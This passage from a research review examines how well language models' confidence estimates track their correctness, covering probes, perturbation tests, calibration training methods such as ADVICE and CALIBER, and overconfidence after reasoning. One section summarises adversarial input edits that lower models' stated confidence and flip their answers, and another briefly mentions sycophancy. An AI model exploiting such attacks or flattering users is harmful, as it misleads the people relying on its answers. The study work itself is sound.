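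Researchers can test for cues in the question without listing them all by hand. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) gave only the text of each question to a tiny language model with 22.7 million parameters, then trained a classifier on its output to predict whether a much larger model, Llama-3-8B, would answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, even though the tiny model has little factual knowledge and no access to Llama.

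On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, Seo and colleagues' probe of Llama's internal state predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.888, but a predictor given only the question reached 0.826. When they made sure that the training and test questions covered different domains, the probe fell to 0.703 and the question-only predictor to 0.576, so the probe's advantage rose from 0.06 to 0.13. Most of the probe's original score therefore came from recognising kinds of question, but the probe also used some information about Llama itself.

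Seo and colleagues treat the difference between the two AUROCs as a measure of the model's self-awareness. This measure is rough because AUROC can't go above 1. Where the cues alone reach 0.83, even perfect confidence could add only 0.17, so removing a cue may increase the difference simply by leaving more room for it.

A better comparison uses two predictors, one based on the cues alone and one based on the cues plus the model's confidence. If the second has a lower Brier score on new questions, the confidence contains information that the cues don't. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, a predictor based only on how hard a question looks would have the same Brier score as model B, 0.15. Adding B's confidence wouldn't change the score, while adding C's would lower it to 0.10. Confidence can still improve the predictions just by reflecting a cue that the researchers left out,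 so the comparison can show more easily that a gain is shallow than that it is deep.

### When knowledge of the topic is enough

Researchers disagree about whether to count topic knowledge as self-knowledge. Seo and colleagues exclude it because one can get it from the question alone. *Confidence Comes from Experience* treats it as a sound basis for confidence and points out that people also judge their chances from how similar problems went before. For each new task, its method searches a record of the model's past tasks for the 50 most similar ones on which the model stated a similar confidence. It then averages their success rate with a new confidence that the model states after seeing the record. In 23 of 24 comparisons, this separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as checking agreement among ten answers, although the model answered only once. Declining the 10% of agent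 tasks with the lowest confidence raised the success rate on the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points.

That seems to be a real improvement, and whether it is enough depends on the decision. To choose between questions or tasks, it is enough to know which ones the model usually gets right. Zhou and colleagues used the certainty at the beginning of a response to decide how many more responses to generate for that question, and the certainty near the end to weight the votes for the final answer. Compared with always generating 256 responses and taking the most common answer, this cut generated tokens by 82.4%, while accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.5%. The saving came from the early estimate, which mostly reflects how hard the question is.

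Confidence based only on a question's difficulty doesn't help in choosing between several answers to that question. As *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out, it gives every answer the same weight, so the weighted vote has the same result as an unweighted one.

Topic knowledge also stays useful only while the model's record of past successes still applies. *Confidence Comes from Experience* found that a record borrowed from another model or dataset usually worked with a small loss, but failed where the models made different errors. A developer who replaces a model should therefore check the old success rates before relying on them. Trained confidence is also worth comparing with a plain table of past success rates by topic. If the table does just as well, it is preferable because it is cheaper and people can inspect and update it.

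An agent like Hathidara's benefits from recognising at the first step which tasks it usually fails, because it can hand them to a person before wasting dozens of steps. But when an attempt goes wrong on a task the agent usually completes, its confidence may stay high, and the person would get no warning from it.

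## Changing the wording or the answer and watching the confidence

Comparing attempts at the same task works only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Researchers can avoid this limit by editing the input and checking whether the model's confidence changes as it should. Rewording a question without changing its meaning should leave confidence in a given answer the same, while replacing a right answer with a wrong one should lower confidence.

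Either test is easy to pass on its own. Model A from the earlier example, which gives every answer 60%, passes the first perfectly and fails the second. Model B, which bases its confidence on how hard a question looks, also passes the first test and fails the second, because swapping the answer doesn't change the question. A model that picks its confidence at random fails the first test, but its confidence will still fall in about half of the answer swaps. Researchers therefore need to run both tests on the same model and check the direction of the change in confidence as well as its size.

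A model's stated confidence can stay stable under rewording and still be far too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) finds stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy on the same answers. When the request for confidence was reworded to ask for a percentage, four of the five models shifted by less than 10 points, and all five remained overconfident. After another rewording, Mistral-7B almost stopped giving readable confidence values, with fewer than 5% of its replies usable on three of the five datasets.

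### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, turn these tests into three scores. Robustness measures how little confidence varies when the prompt changes but the answer keeps its meaning. They take the standard deviation of each question's confidence values across prompts, average these deviations over all questions, and subtract the result from 1. Stability is calculated the same way, but the prompt stays fixed and the wording of the answer changes, for example from "ovary" to "the ovary".

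Sensitivity measures whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer does. The researchers sample ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. With $A_i$ for the largest group, $B_i$ for the smallest, and $D$ for the average absolute gap in confidence between the answers in two groups, the score is

$$\text{Sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|D(A_i,B_i)-D(A_i,A_i)\bigr|$$

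If a model gives 90% to every version of its most common answer and 70% to its rarest one, that question contributes 0.2.

In a simulation, an estimator reported only each question's success rate and ignored the answer. Like model B, it did well on the usual scores, with an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Its stability was a perfect 1, but its sensitivity was 0.

They then tested nine real models, including GPT-4o, on four sets of factual questions. The methods in the table include P(True), the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether an answer is right. Another method rescales the token probability with a curve fitted on training questions.

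| Average over nine models | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.904 | 0.993 | 0.065 | 0.629 | 0.384 |
| Token probability | 0.916 | 0.973 | 0.194 | 0.729 | 0.280 |
| Token probability, rescaled | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.045 | 0.766 | 0.162 |
| P(True) | 0.939 | 0.985 | 0.229 | 0.774 | 0.256 |
| Separate classifier | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.072 | 0.754 | 0.117 |
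| Random numbers | 0.728 | 0.754 | 0.091 | 0.489 | 0.262 |

Stated confidence was very stable but less sensitive than random numbers. The separate classifier was also less sensitive than random numbers, although it had the best calibration and robustness. Only token probability and P(True) were clearly more sensitive than random numbers. The sensitivity of stated confidence varied by model: it was 0.150 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.013 in one of the OLMo models.

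The comparison with random numbers is a little unfair, because their sensitivity comes from noise. The scores also depend on how much of the scale a method uses. Rescaling the token probability squeezed its values together, which raised robustness from 0.916 to 0.984 and cut sensitivity from 0.194 to 0.045. Comparing the effects of changing the answer and changing the prompt within one method is more informative. Stated confidence depended more on the prompt than on the answer. Changing the answer moved it by 0.065, while changing the prompt gave it a typical spread of 0.096. The reverse was true for P(True), where the figures were 0.229 and 0.061 (author's arithmetic).

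The robustness scores aren't fully comparable either. Xia and colleagues tested stated confidence by varying the request for confidence, including its scale, but tested the other methods by varying the request for an answer. When they varied the request for an answer for stated confidence too, its robustness rose to 0.968, higher than that of token probability or P(True). An average can also hide large swings. GPT-4o gave the same answer to a question about a children's television series under every prompt, but its stated confidence ranged from 5% to 95%.

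The sensitivity score's main weakness is that it ignores whether confidence moves in the right direction. On a biology question with the answer "ovary", GPT-4o stated 90% confidence in the right answer and 95% in a wrong one that named the Fallopian tubes. This counts as a sensitivity of 0.05, although the confidence moved the wrong way. P(True) was 1.00 for the right answer and 0.00 for the wrong one. The researchers left correctness out on purpose, so that others could use the score on unmarked answers. But a model could score well by reporting how typical each answer is of its own output, since the formula compares the model's most common answer with its rarest.

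### Training confidence to depend on the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, suspected that models are overconfident because their stated confidence hardly depends on the answer. They showed Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B the same question with different answers and recorded how likely each model was to state each confidence value. They compared these distributions in pairs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. The divergences clustered near 0, even when one answer was right and the other wrong.

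They count two distributions as similar if the divergence between them is at most 0.1, which is generous. If a model chooses between two confidence values, and the probability of the higher one is 90% after one answer and 50% after another, the divergence is only about 0.10 (author's arithmetic). The cluster near 0 doesn't depend on the threshold, though.

Their training method, also called ADVICE, uses pairs of answers to the same trivia question. One pair has "Nevada" and "California" as answers to a question about which state renewed Mike Tyson's boxing licence in 1998. If $\mu_+$ is the model's average confidence in the right answer and $\mu_-$ its average confidence in the wrong one, two of the penalties are

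$$L_{\text{margin}}=\max\bigl(0,\,1-(\mu_+-\mu_-)\bigr),\qquad L_{\text{sum}}=\bigl|1-(\mu_++\mu_-)\bigr|$$

If the model is 90% confident in Nevada and 80% confident in California, the first two penalties are 0.9 and 0.7. If its confidence in California is 10% instead, they are 0.2 and 0. A third penalty applies while the divergence between the two confidence distributions is below 0.6, and a fourth term preserves the model's ability to answer.

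This design prevents a model from scoring well by relying on the cues that caused problems in earlier sections. A model that bases its confidence on a question's topic or apparent difficulty gives both answers the same confidence, so it receives the full margin penalty on every pair.

But the training leaves another shortcut open, because the model could satisfy the penalties by giving high confidence to its usual answer and low confidence to anything else. The researchers kept only the questions that the model normally got right and drew the wrong answers from its less typical responses, so the right answer to every training question was the one the model would usually give. With this shortcut, the model's confidence would be close to a measure of how consistently it gives an answer, and it would be high even for wrong answers that the model habitually gives.

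They trained only on TriviaQA and tested on it and two other datasets, MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and LogiQA (a set of logic problems). ConfTuner, the main rival method, fine-tunes a model with a version of the Brier score.

| AUROC / ECE | TriviaQA | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 0.53 / 0.22 | 0.50 / 0.21 | 0.51 / 0.39 |
| Gemma, ConfTuner | 0.83 / 0.06 | 0.76 / 0.11 | 0.71 / 0.18 |
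| Gemma, ADVICE | 0.77 / 0.06 | 0.66 / 0.06 | 0.58 / 0.12 |
| Llama, untrained | 0.56 / 0.17 | 0.51 / 0.27 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| Llama, ConfTuner | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.58 / 0.14 | 0.54 / 0.29 |
| Llama, ADVICE | 0.77 / 0.10 | 0.69 / 0.09 | 0.58 / 0.23 |
| Mistral, untrained | 0.52 / 0.33 | 0.52 / 0.35 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Mistral, ConfTuner | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.71 / 0.36 | 0.63 / 0.25 |
| Mistral, ADVICE | 0.75 / 0.15 | 0.63 / 0.29 | 0.59 / 0.36 |

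ADVICE improved both scores on every dataset, and accuracy rose by at most three points, so the gains aren't a side effect of better answers. Discrimination carried over partly to MMLU and only weakly to LogiQA. On LogiQA, lower confidence explains most of the improvement. Gemma's Brier score there fell from 0.404 to 0.258, but a model that gave every answer 72% confidence, matching Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA, would have scored about 0.29 (author's arithmetic).

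The paper reports that ADVICE beat ConfTuner in 19 of 24 comparisons on the two unseen datasets, although its published averages seem to show 16 (author's count). Most of those wins are on calibration. ConfTuner had the higher AUROC on both datasets for Gemma and Mistral, even though it isn't specifically trained to tie confidence to the answer. This weakens the claim that models estimate confidence poorly mainly because they ignore the answer. ConfTuner may do better here because it can also learn which questions are hard, whereas ADVICE trains only on questions the model gets right.

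On SciQ, an easy science set where accuracy was mostly above 90%, ADVICE raised ECE from 0.05 to 0.14 for Gemma and from 0.04 to 0.08 for Llama, although AUROC improved for all three models. The sum penalty may be partly responsible. When it was added to a simpler version of the training, Llama's ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.06 on MMLU but rose from 0.06 to 0.20 on TriviaQA. A term that mostly lowers confidence would improve calibration where the model is often wrong and worsen it where the model is usually right.

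The training used letter grades and single digits, but calibration also improved when the researchers asked for confidence as words, decimals or percentages. ECE was well below the untrained models', falling from 0.30 to 0.13 for Llama's percentages on MMLU. The researchers didn't report AUROC for these formats, so a general drop in confidence could account for much of the improvement.

To check whether the trained models used the answer, the researchers replaced it with blank padding. The untrained models remained highly confident even with the answer missing, while the trained ones lowered their confidence sharply. This is good evidence that training made confidence depend on the answer. It doesn't show that the models can recognise a wrong answer, because a model that could only detect a missing answer would also lower its confidence.

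A more demanding version of the swap would use questions that the model usually gets wrong and replace its usual answer with the right one. Confidence should then rise. If it falls, the confidence probably reflects which answer the model tends to give. When researchers supply a wrong answer that the model would never produce, unfamiliarity alone can lower its confidence. Kim and Kang found that even a change of spelling can affect confidence.

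### The model's own answer and the user's

Researchers can also keep the answer and change who appears to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this on MMLU with six open models. Presenting an answer as the model's own raised confidence by an average of 16 percentage points when measured with P(True), 18 with a written percentage, and 27 with phrases from "very low" to "very high". With written percentages, the increase ranged from 1.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B to 35 in Qwen3-30B. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in its own answers, by 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods.

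The effect also appeared outside multiple-choice questions. With written percentages, it averaged 10 points on GSM8K's mathematics problems, 8 on TruthfulQA and 17 on a version of MMLU without options. One might expect the opposite from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, which should make them more confident in a user's answer.

The answers here are only presented as the model's own. On MMLU, the researchers put each of the four options into the model's reply in turn, including options it wouldn't have chosen.

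The researchers suggest asking for confidence as if the user had written the answer, which lowered ECE on MMLU by an average of 0.10 to 0.26. This simple change may help with overconfidence, but only one in four options is right, so average confidence should be 25%, and almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will improve its ECE. The researchers measured ECE, Brier score and average confidence, which don't establish how much of the gain came from better discrimination.

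### Rival answers that can't all be right

At most one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found average totals of 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared to be the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared to be the user's. That is an average of 50% to 79% per option in the first case and 34% to 61% in the second (author's arithmetic).

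This test catches the model that always assigns 60%, because its total across the four options is 240%, but it misses a model that assigns 25% to every option. A total of 100% means that the confidence values are consistent with one another, but the model may still assign the highest one to a wrong answer.

Open questions don't come with answer options, so Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, have the model generate plausible alternatives to its own answer and rate its confidence in each one separately. Rating them separately matters because a model that sees all the alternatives together can simply choose ratings that add up to 100%.

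They also use the total to correct the model's confidence. If $c_0$ is its confidence in the main answer and $c_j$ its confidence in rival $j$, the corrected value is

$$c_{\text{norm}}=\frac{c_0}{\max\bigl(1,\;c_0+\sum_j w_jc_j\bigr)}$$

The weights $w_j$ reduce the influence of rival answers that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer. In one example, a model with no information about Kang Ji-hwan assigns 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The total is 120%, so each corrected value is 50%.

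The researchers call this readiness to accept whatever claim is presented "suggestibility", and they expected more of it where the model knows less. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-8B's totals were often above 100%, and they were higher on average for questions it got wrong. The next table shows the effect of the correction. Confidence here is P(True), with "Yes" in place of "True", rather than a percentage written by the model.

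| | AUROC before / after | ECE before / after | Brier before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.24 / 0.17 | 0.24 / 0.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.39 / 0.08 | 0.38 / 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.19 / 0.17 | 0.21 / 0.19 |
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.30 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.64 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.16 | 0.55 / 0.22 |
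| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.62 / 0.66 | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.20 |

The correction divides confidence by at least 1, so it can only lower it, and a lower ECE is expected in models that were so overconfident. But the rise in AUROC shows that the rivals add information, because lowering every value by the same factor would leave AUROC unchanged. Some of that information may be about the question rather than the answer, since an obscure question can make every rival sound plausible, and the pooled AUROC can't separate the two kinds of information.

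The full method averages the corrected confidence with output consistency, which raised AUROC further in all six cases. The results were weaker with written percentages and a simpler way of generating rivals. In that setup, the corrected confidence had an AUROC on SimpleQA of only 0.61 for GPT-4.1 and 0.60 for Gemini.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin acknowledge that the totals should be similar for right answers and for misconceptions. A model that wrongly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia, for example, may give Sydney 95% and Canberra 5%. The total is already 100%, so the correction changes nothing. A coherence test can therefore detect a model that gives high confidence to too many answers, but not one that gives high confidence to a single false answer. Damani and colleagues' similar check on their trained models has the same limit.

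### Adversarial changes to the input

Ordinary rewordings indicate how much confidence varies in normal use, whereas adversarial changes are chosen to do the most damage. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested the effect of adversarial changes on stated confidence, mainly in Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with further checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four models are now old. Small changes meant to preserve the meaning cut average confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answer. In the worst cases, every originally correct answer changed. Most of the defences they tried had little effect or made matters worse.

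The typical effect was smaller. Over 24 combinations of model, dataset and way of asking, two of the methods lowered average confidence by 5.8 and 7.6 percentage points. They also changed 22% and 42% of the answers that had originally been right, and 35% and 74% of those that had been wrong.

These figures come from a deliberate search for harmful changes, so they describe a worst case rather than the variation a normal user would see. They also don't show whether calibration training helps. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an adversarial test of calibration-trained models. Training might tie confidence more closely to the answer, or it might teach a model to react to surface features that an adversary can easily change.

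### When an edit also changes the answer

Confidence should fall when an edit makes the model switch from a right answer to a wrong one, so a fall is not always a fault. Suppose a model's average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, and a rewording lowers its accuracy to 70%. If its confidence stays at 80%, the model looks perfectly robust but is now overconfident by 10 points. It would still be calibrated on average if its confidence fell to 70%, though it would look less robust.

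*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) avoids this confusion by reporting the changes separately. In its test of whether one sentence follows from another, heavy typing errors lowered a 0.8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10 percentage points and changed 17% of its answers. Between 10% and 13.5% of all answers must therefore have gone from right to wrong (author's arithmetic). ECE rose by only 0.03, and the confidence interval for that change included zero. If the model was overconfident before and after, its average confidence must have fallen by about 7 points. A robustness score would penalize this drop, although most of it was justified. Larger models changed only 5% to 8% of their answers.

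Researchers can address this by splitting the results by whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, its correctness did too, so any shift in confidence comes from the wording alone. Xia and colleagues measure robustness only on these cases. If the answer changed, researchers can check whether confidence fell when a right answer became wrong and rose when a wrong one became right. A model that has only lowered its average confidence won't show this pattern, nor will one that bases its confidence on the topic.

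Unchanged answers tend to be the ones on which the model is most settled, so reporting only those may make the model's confidence look steadier than it is on the questions where people most need it to be steady. A study should therefore also report how many answers changed and how their accuracy changed. In the same audit, surface edits caused smaller confidence errors than those found on unedited questions from HANS, a dataset on which a familiar shortcut gives the wrong answer.

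## Testing whether confidence follows the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can edit that text as well as the question and the answer. Reasoning can give a model real evidence, such as when it substitutes its answer back into an equation and finds that both sides match, which makes the answer more likely to be right. But reasoning also produces a long text that leads towards one answer, and a model may become more confident simply because that text sounds conclusive.

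### Confidence with and without reasoning

Fu, Conde and colleagues ran an early test in *Multiple Choice Questions* (January 2025). They gave MMLU's more than 15,000 questions to seven models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered every question twice, once with only a letter and once after at least three steps of reasoning. The researchers recorded the token probability of the letter the model chose each time.

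Every model was more confident after reasoning. Some of the increase was justified, because accuracy rose too, but confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. Confidence in right answers started higher and so had less room to rise, which may explain part of that difference.

The questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning are better evidence, because its accuracy on them is the same in both cases. On these questions, ECE rose with reasoning for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. On the full set, ECE rose for five of the seven models but fell from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o, probably because reasoning made it more accurate.

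Confidence could rise even when the reasoning contradicted the answer. One question asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. The model's reasoning wrongly listed bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, as a symptom. The model still chose bradycardia, the correct answer, and was about 10 percentage points more confident than when it had answered directly. In another example, coherent but mistaken reasoning led to a wrong answer with a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning. Confidence may therefore still carry some information about correctness, though two selected examples can't establish how much.

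### An answer that repeats the conclusion

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues offer an explanation in a later study, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They sampled 64 responses to each question from three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For every model and dataset, in at least 94% of the responses, the model gave its final answer a probability above 99%, whether or not the answer was right.

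The researchers suspected that the answer token only copies the conclusion of the reasoning. To test this, they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to a different option. Between 92% and 100% of the answers switched to that option, and the model again gave them a probability close to 1. A model that assessed the new reasoning should have become much less sure, because the reasoning wasn't about the question. This suggests that the probability reflects how sure the model is of what the reasoning concluded, rather than whether the conclusion is true.

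Token probability after reasoning therefore mostly measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer. Stated confidence could still contain more information, because the model writes it separately.

Yaldiz and colleagues also changed the training to reduce this overconfidence. After a right answer, training pushes the answer's probability towards 1. After a wrong answer, it pushes the probabilities towards an even split among the $K$ options. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the best token probability under this rule is

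$$p+\frac{1-p}{K}$$

which is always higher than $p$ (author's derivation). When there are only two options, an answer with an 80% chance of being right would get 90%. The method therefore leaves some overconfidence in place, but much less than before. On CommonsenseQA, the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE was 0.11 with the new rule and 0.15 with ordinary reinforcement learning. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests that it hadn't trained on, the figures were 0.06 and 0.14. The published results cover accuracy and calibration, so they don't establish whether discrimination improved as well.

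### What a useful update looks like

Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. Before it starts reasoning, its best confidence is 60%. After reasoning it checks its answer, and the check succeeds for 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, its confidence after a successful check should be

$$\frac{0.6\times0.95}{0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.2}=\frac{0.57}{0.65}\approx0.88$$

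After a failed check, the same calculation gives 0.03/0.35, or about 9%. These updates lower the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.10 (author's arithmetic).

The check succeeds in 65% of attempts, so average confidence after reasoning is 0.65 × 0.88 + 0.35 × 0.09, which is 60% again. This holds in general. If the model's confidence equals the true probability both before and after reasoning, then over many attempts at a question

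$$\mathbb{E}[\,c_{\text{after}}\mid\text{question}\,]=c_{\text{before}}$$

If confidence rises on average, it was too low before or is too high afterwards. Useful reasoning raises confidence in the right attempts at a question and lowers it in the wrong ones, and the changes cancel out. This rule doesn't apply to the comparison by Fu and colleagues, where the lower confidence was in a direct answer, because reasoning can make the answer itself more accurate.

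### CALIBER: confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, June 2026) trains models to state both figures, while earlier methods such as RLCR have them state their confidence only once.

The model makes 32 attempts at each training question. The target for its confidence before reasoning is $s$, the share of those attempts that were right. The target for its confidence after answering is $z$, which is 1 if this particular attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong. With $f=1$ for a correctly formatted reply, the reward is

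$$R=z+f+\bigl[1-(c_{\text{before}}-s)^2\bigr]+\bigl[1-(c_{\text{after}}-z)^2\bigr]$$

The choice of target matters most when the model gives its confidence after answering. Before reasoning, the model can't know how this attempt will turn out, so the best confidence under either target is its success rate on the question. Averaging over 32 attempts only makes the signal less noisy. After the answer, a target of $s$ would teach the model to estimate how hard the question is, because right and wrong attempts at the same question would have the same target.

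Training has to happen in two stages. The algorithm learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same question. All 32 attempts have the same $s$, so if the model states nearly the same confidence each time, the rewards barely differ and the algorithm learns little. When the researchers trained everything at once, the confidence stated before reasoning collapsed to a handful of values. They therefore trained that confidence alone for 400 of the 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model, and for 100 steps in a 30-billion-parameter one.

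Both models were trained on 30,000 mathematics problems. The table compares their post-answer confidence with that of two alternatives, RLCR and COREA-lite, which produce a confidence estimate only after the answer. The target for that estimate is the outcome of the attempt in RLCR and the question's success rate in COREA-lite.

| ECE / AUROC | Held-out mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
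| 7B, before calibration training | 0.208 / 0.644 | 0.419 / 0.584 | 0.276 / 0.763 | 0.720 / 0.592 |
| 7B, RLCR | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.149 / 0.601 | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.546 / 0.655 |
| 7B, COREA-lite | 0.079 / 0.793 | 0.218 / 0.622 | 0.121 / 0.840 | 0.464 / 0.657 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 / 0.806 | 0.093 / 0.585 | 0.082 / 0.809 | 0.296 / 0.669 |
| 30B, before calibration training | 0.137 / 0.609 | 0.248 / 0.626 | 0.298 / 0.597 | 0.887 / 0.583 |
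| 30B, RLCR | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.130 / 0.618 | 0.144 / 0.808 | 0.437 / 0.670 |
| 30B, COREA-lite | 0.039 / 0.787 | 0.090 / 0.733 | 0.183 / 0.868 | 0.492 / 0.683 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 / 0.797 | 0.025 / 0.731 | 0.111 / 0.857 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

CALIBER has the lowest ECE of these methods everywhere, although another method in the study beat it on SimpleQA with the larger model. But its AUROC was only within 0.013 of COREA-lite's on held-out mathematics, and lower than COREA-lite's on TriviaQA for both models, even though COREA-lite's target contains no information about which attempt succeeded. Recognising hard questions is apparently enough to reach an AUROC of about 0.8 here. These AUROCs are pooled across questions. With three answers to each mathematics question, fewer than one in a thousand right–wrong pairs came from the same question (author's arithmetic).

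On GPQA, the smaller model's ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.093 while its AUROC stayed at about 0.585. It had become less confident overall but no better at picking out its errors. Its Brier score was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have got by always stating 38%, its actual accuracy (author's arithmetic). The larger model did learn something useful for GPQA, with a Brier score of 0.205 against 0.244 for the equivalent constant. On TriviaQA, both models clearly beat the constant. But on SimpleQA, where only 5% of the answers were right, their Brier scores were 0.163 and 0.214, while a constant 5% would have scored 0.05. Choosing these constants requires knowing the accuracy in advance, but they show roughly how far the confidence was from a sensible average.

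### How CALIBER's confidence changed during reasoning

The two confidence figures let us check the updates themselves. The last column of the next table weights the changes by the share of right and wrong answers (author's arithmetic).

| Average confidence, before → after | Right answers | Wrong answers | Change over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 79% → 84% | 63% → 55% | +2 points |
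| 7B, GPQA | 53% → 47% | 51% → 41% | −9 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 64% → 81% | 51% → 54% | +12 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 43% → 47% | 37% → 34% | −3 |
| 30B, mathematics | 94% → 87% | 91% → 65% | −10 |
| 30B, GPQA | 89% → 65% | 89% → 50% | −30 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 90% → 80% | 89% → 53% | −21 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 88% → 53% | 88% → 44% | −43 |

In all eight cases, the change in confidence was more favourable for right answers than for wrong ones, as useful reasoning should produce. But the average change should be close to zero, and the larger model's was far below that. Its confidence before reasoning was around 90% on every dataset, including SimpleQA, so most of the drop corrected a poor starting estimate. The smaller model had the opposite problem on TriviaQA, where reasoning made it slightly more confident even in its wrong answers.

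Finlay and colleagues suggest that CALIBER works well on unfamiliar questions because it makes the model estimate a question's difficulty before committing to a line of reasoning. This explanation fits poorly with the results for the larger model, whose confidence before reasoning hardly varied with difficulty.

The averages also can't show whether a model's confidence changed because of the quality of its own attempt or because its reasoning revealed that the question was harder than it looked. Comparing confidence updates across repeated attempts at the same question would rule out the second explanation.

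The researchers also swapped the targets, training the model to predict the outcome of its attempt before reasoning and the question's success rate afterwards. ECE was lower with the original targets on all three unfamiliar datasets. For the larger model on GPQA, it was 0.025 with the original targets and 0.143 with them swapped. AUROC differed by less than 0.03 on these datasets and was sometimes higher with the targets swapped. Matching the targets to the information available when the model makes each prediction therefore improves calibration on new material, but there is little sign that it improves the ranking of answers.

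### Phrases that go with high confidence

If tone affects confidence, particular phrases in the reasoning might raise or lower it. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for such phrases. Their study, *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, is also listed as *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*. Nine open models answered 21,500 multiple-choice questions from five datasets, covering mathematics, science, reading and common sense. The researchers added "So, the answer is" to each piece of reasoning and read the token probability of the chosen option.

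They then counted phrases of one to five words and predicted confidence from the counts. For response $i$, with confidence $y_i$ and phrase counts $\mathbf f_i$, the regression chooses the weights $\boldsymbol\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\Bigl(y_i-\frac{\mathbf f_i^{\top}\boldsymbol\beta}{\lVert\mathbf f_i\rVert_2}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

$D$ is the number of responses. Dividing by the length of the count vector keeps long reasoning from dominating. The last term penalises non-zero weights, so most phrases end up with a weight of zero and only those that help the prediction keep a non-zero weight.

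In two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, "looking", "option" and "answer" were associated with higher confidence, and "stuck" and "mistake" with lower confidence. But the same phrase often had a positive weight in one model and a negative weight in another. The paper's discussion lists "perhaps" among the expressions that raise confidence in both R1 models, but its table gives the word on its own strongly negative weights in both.

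Other phrases with negative weights were "km upstream", "selling price" and "pythagorean theorem". These identify a mathematics problem but don't indicate tone. The regression pools mathematics with reading comprehension, so some of its weights probably reflect the topic.

The researchers ran another regression, this time predicting correctness, to rule out that the phrases simply go with correct answers. For the six reasoning models, most of these regressions had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which suggests that they gave every answer the same probability. A phrase with no weight in these failed regressions could still be related to correctness. Althoubi's count of words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted correctness in one model until he controlled for length.

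### Suppressing and injecting the phrases

To test whether certain phrases cause overconfidence, Ozaki and colleagues took the five with the largest positive weights for each model. They then told each model to reason again and either avoid its five phrases (suppression) or use them (injection). If the phrases do cause overconfidence, suppression should lower ECE and injection should raise it.

| ECE / accuracy | Normal reasoning | Suppression | Injection |
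|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 / 0.627 | 0.318 / 0.630 | 0.312 / 0.616 |
| R1 Llama | 0.245 / 0.620 | 0.079 / 0.251 | 0.267 / 0.488 |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 / 0.759 | 0.166 / 0.826 | 0.167 / 0.815 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 / 0.510 | 0.334 / 0.553 | 0.409 / 0.496 |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 / 0.795 | 0.194 / 0.734 | 0.209 / 0.714 |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 / 0.783 | 0.191 / 0.795 | 0.197 / 0.791 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.121 / 0.382 | 0.146 / 0.282 | 0.148 / 0.240 |
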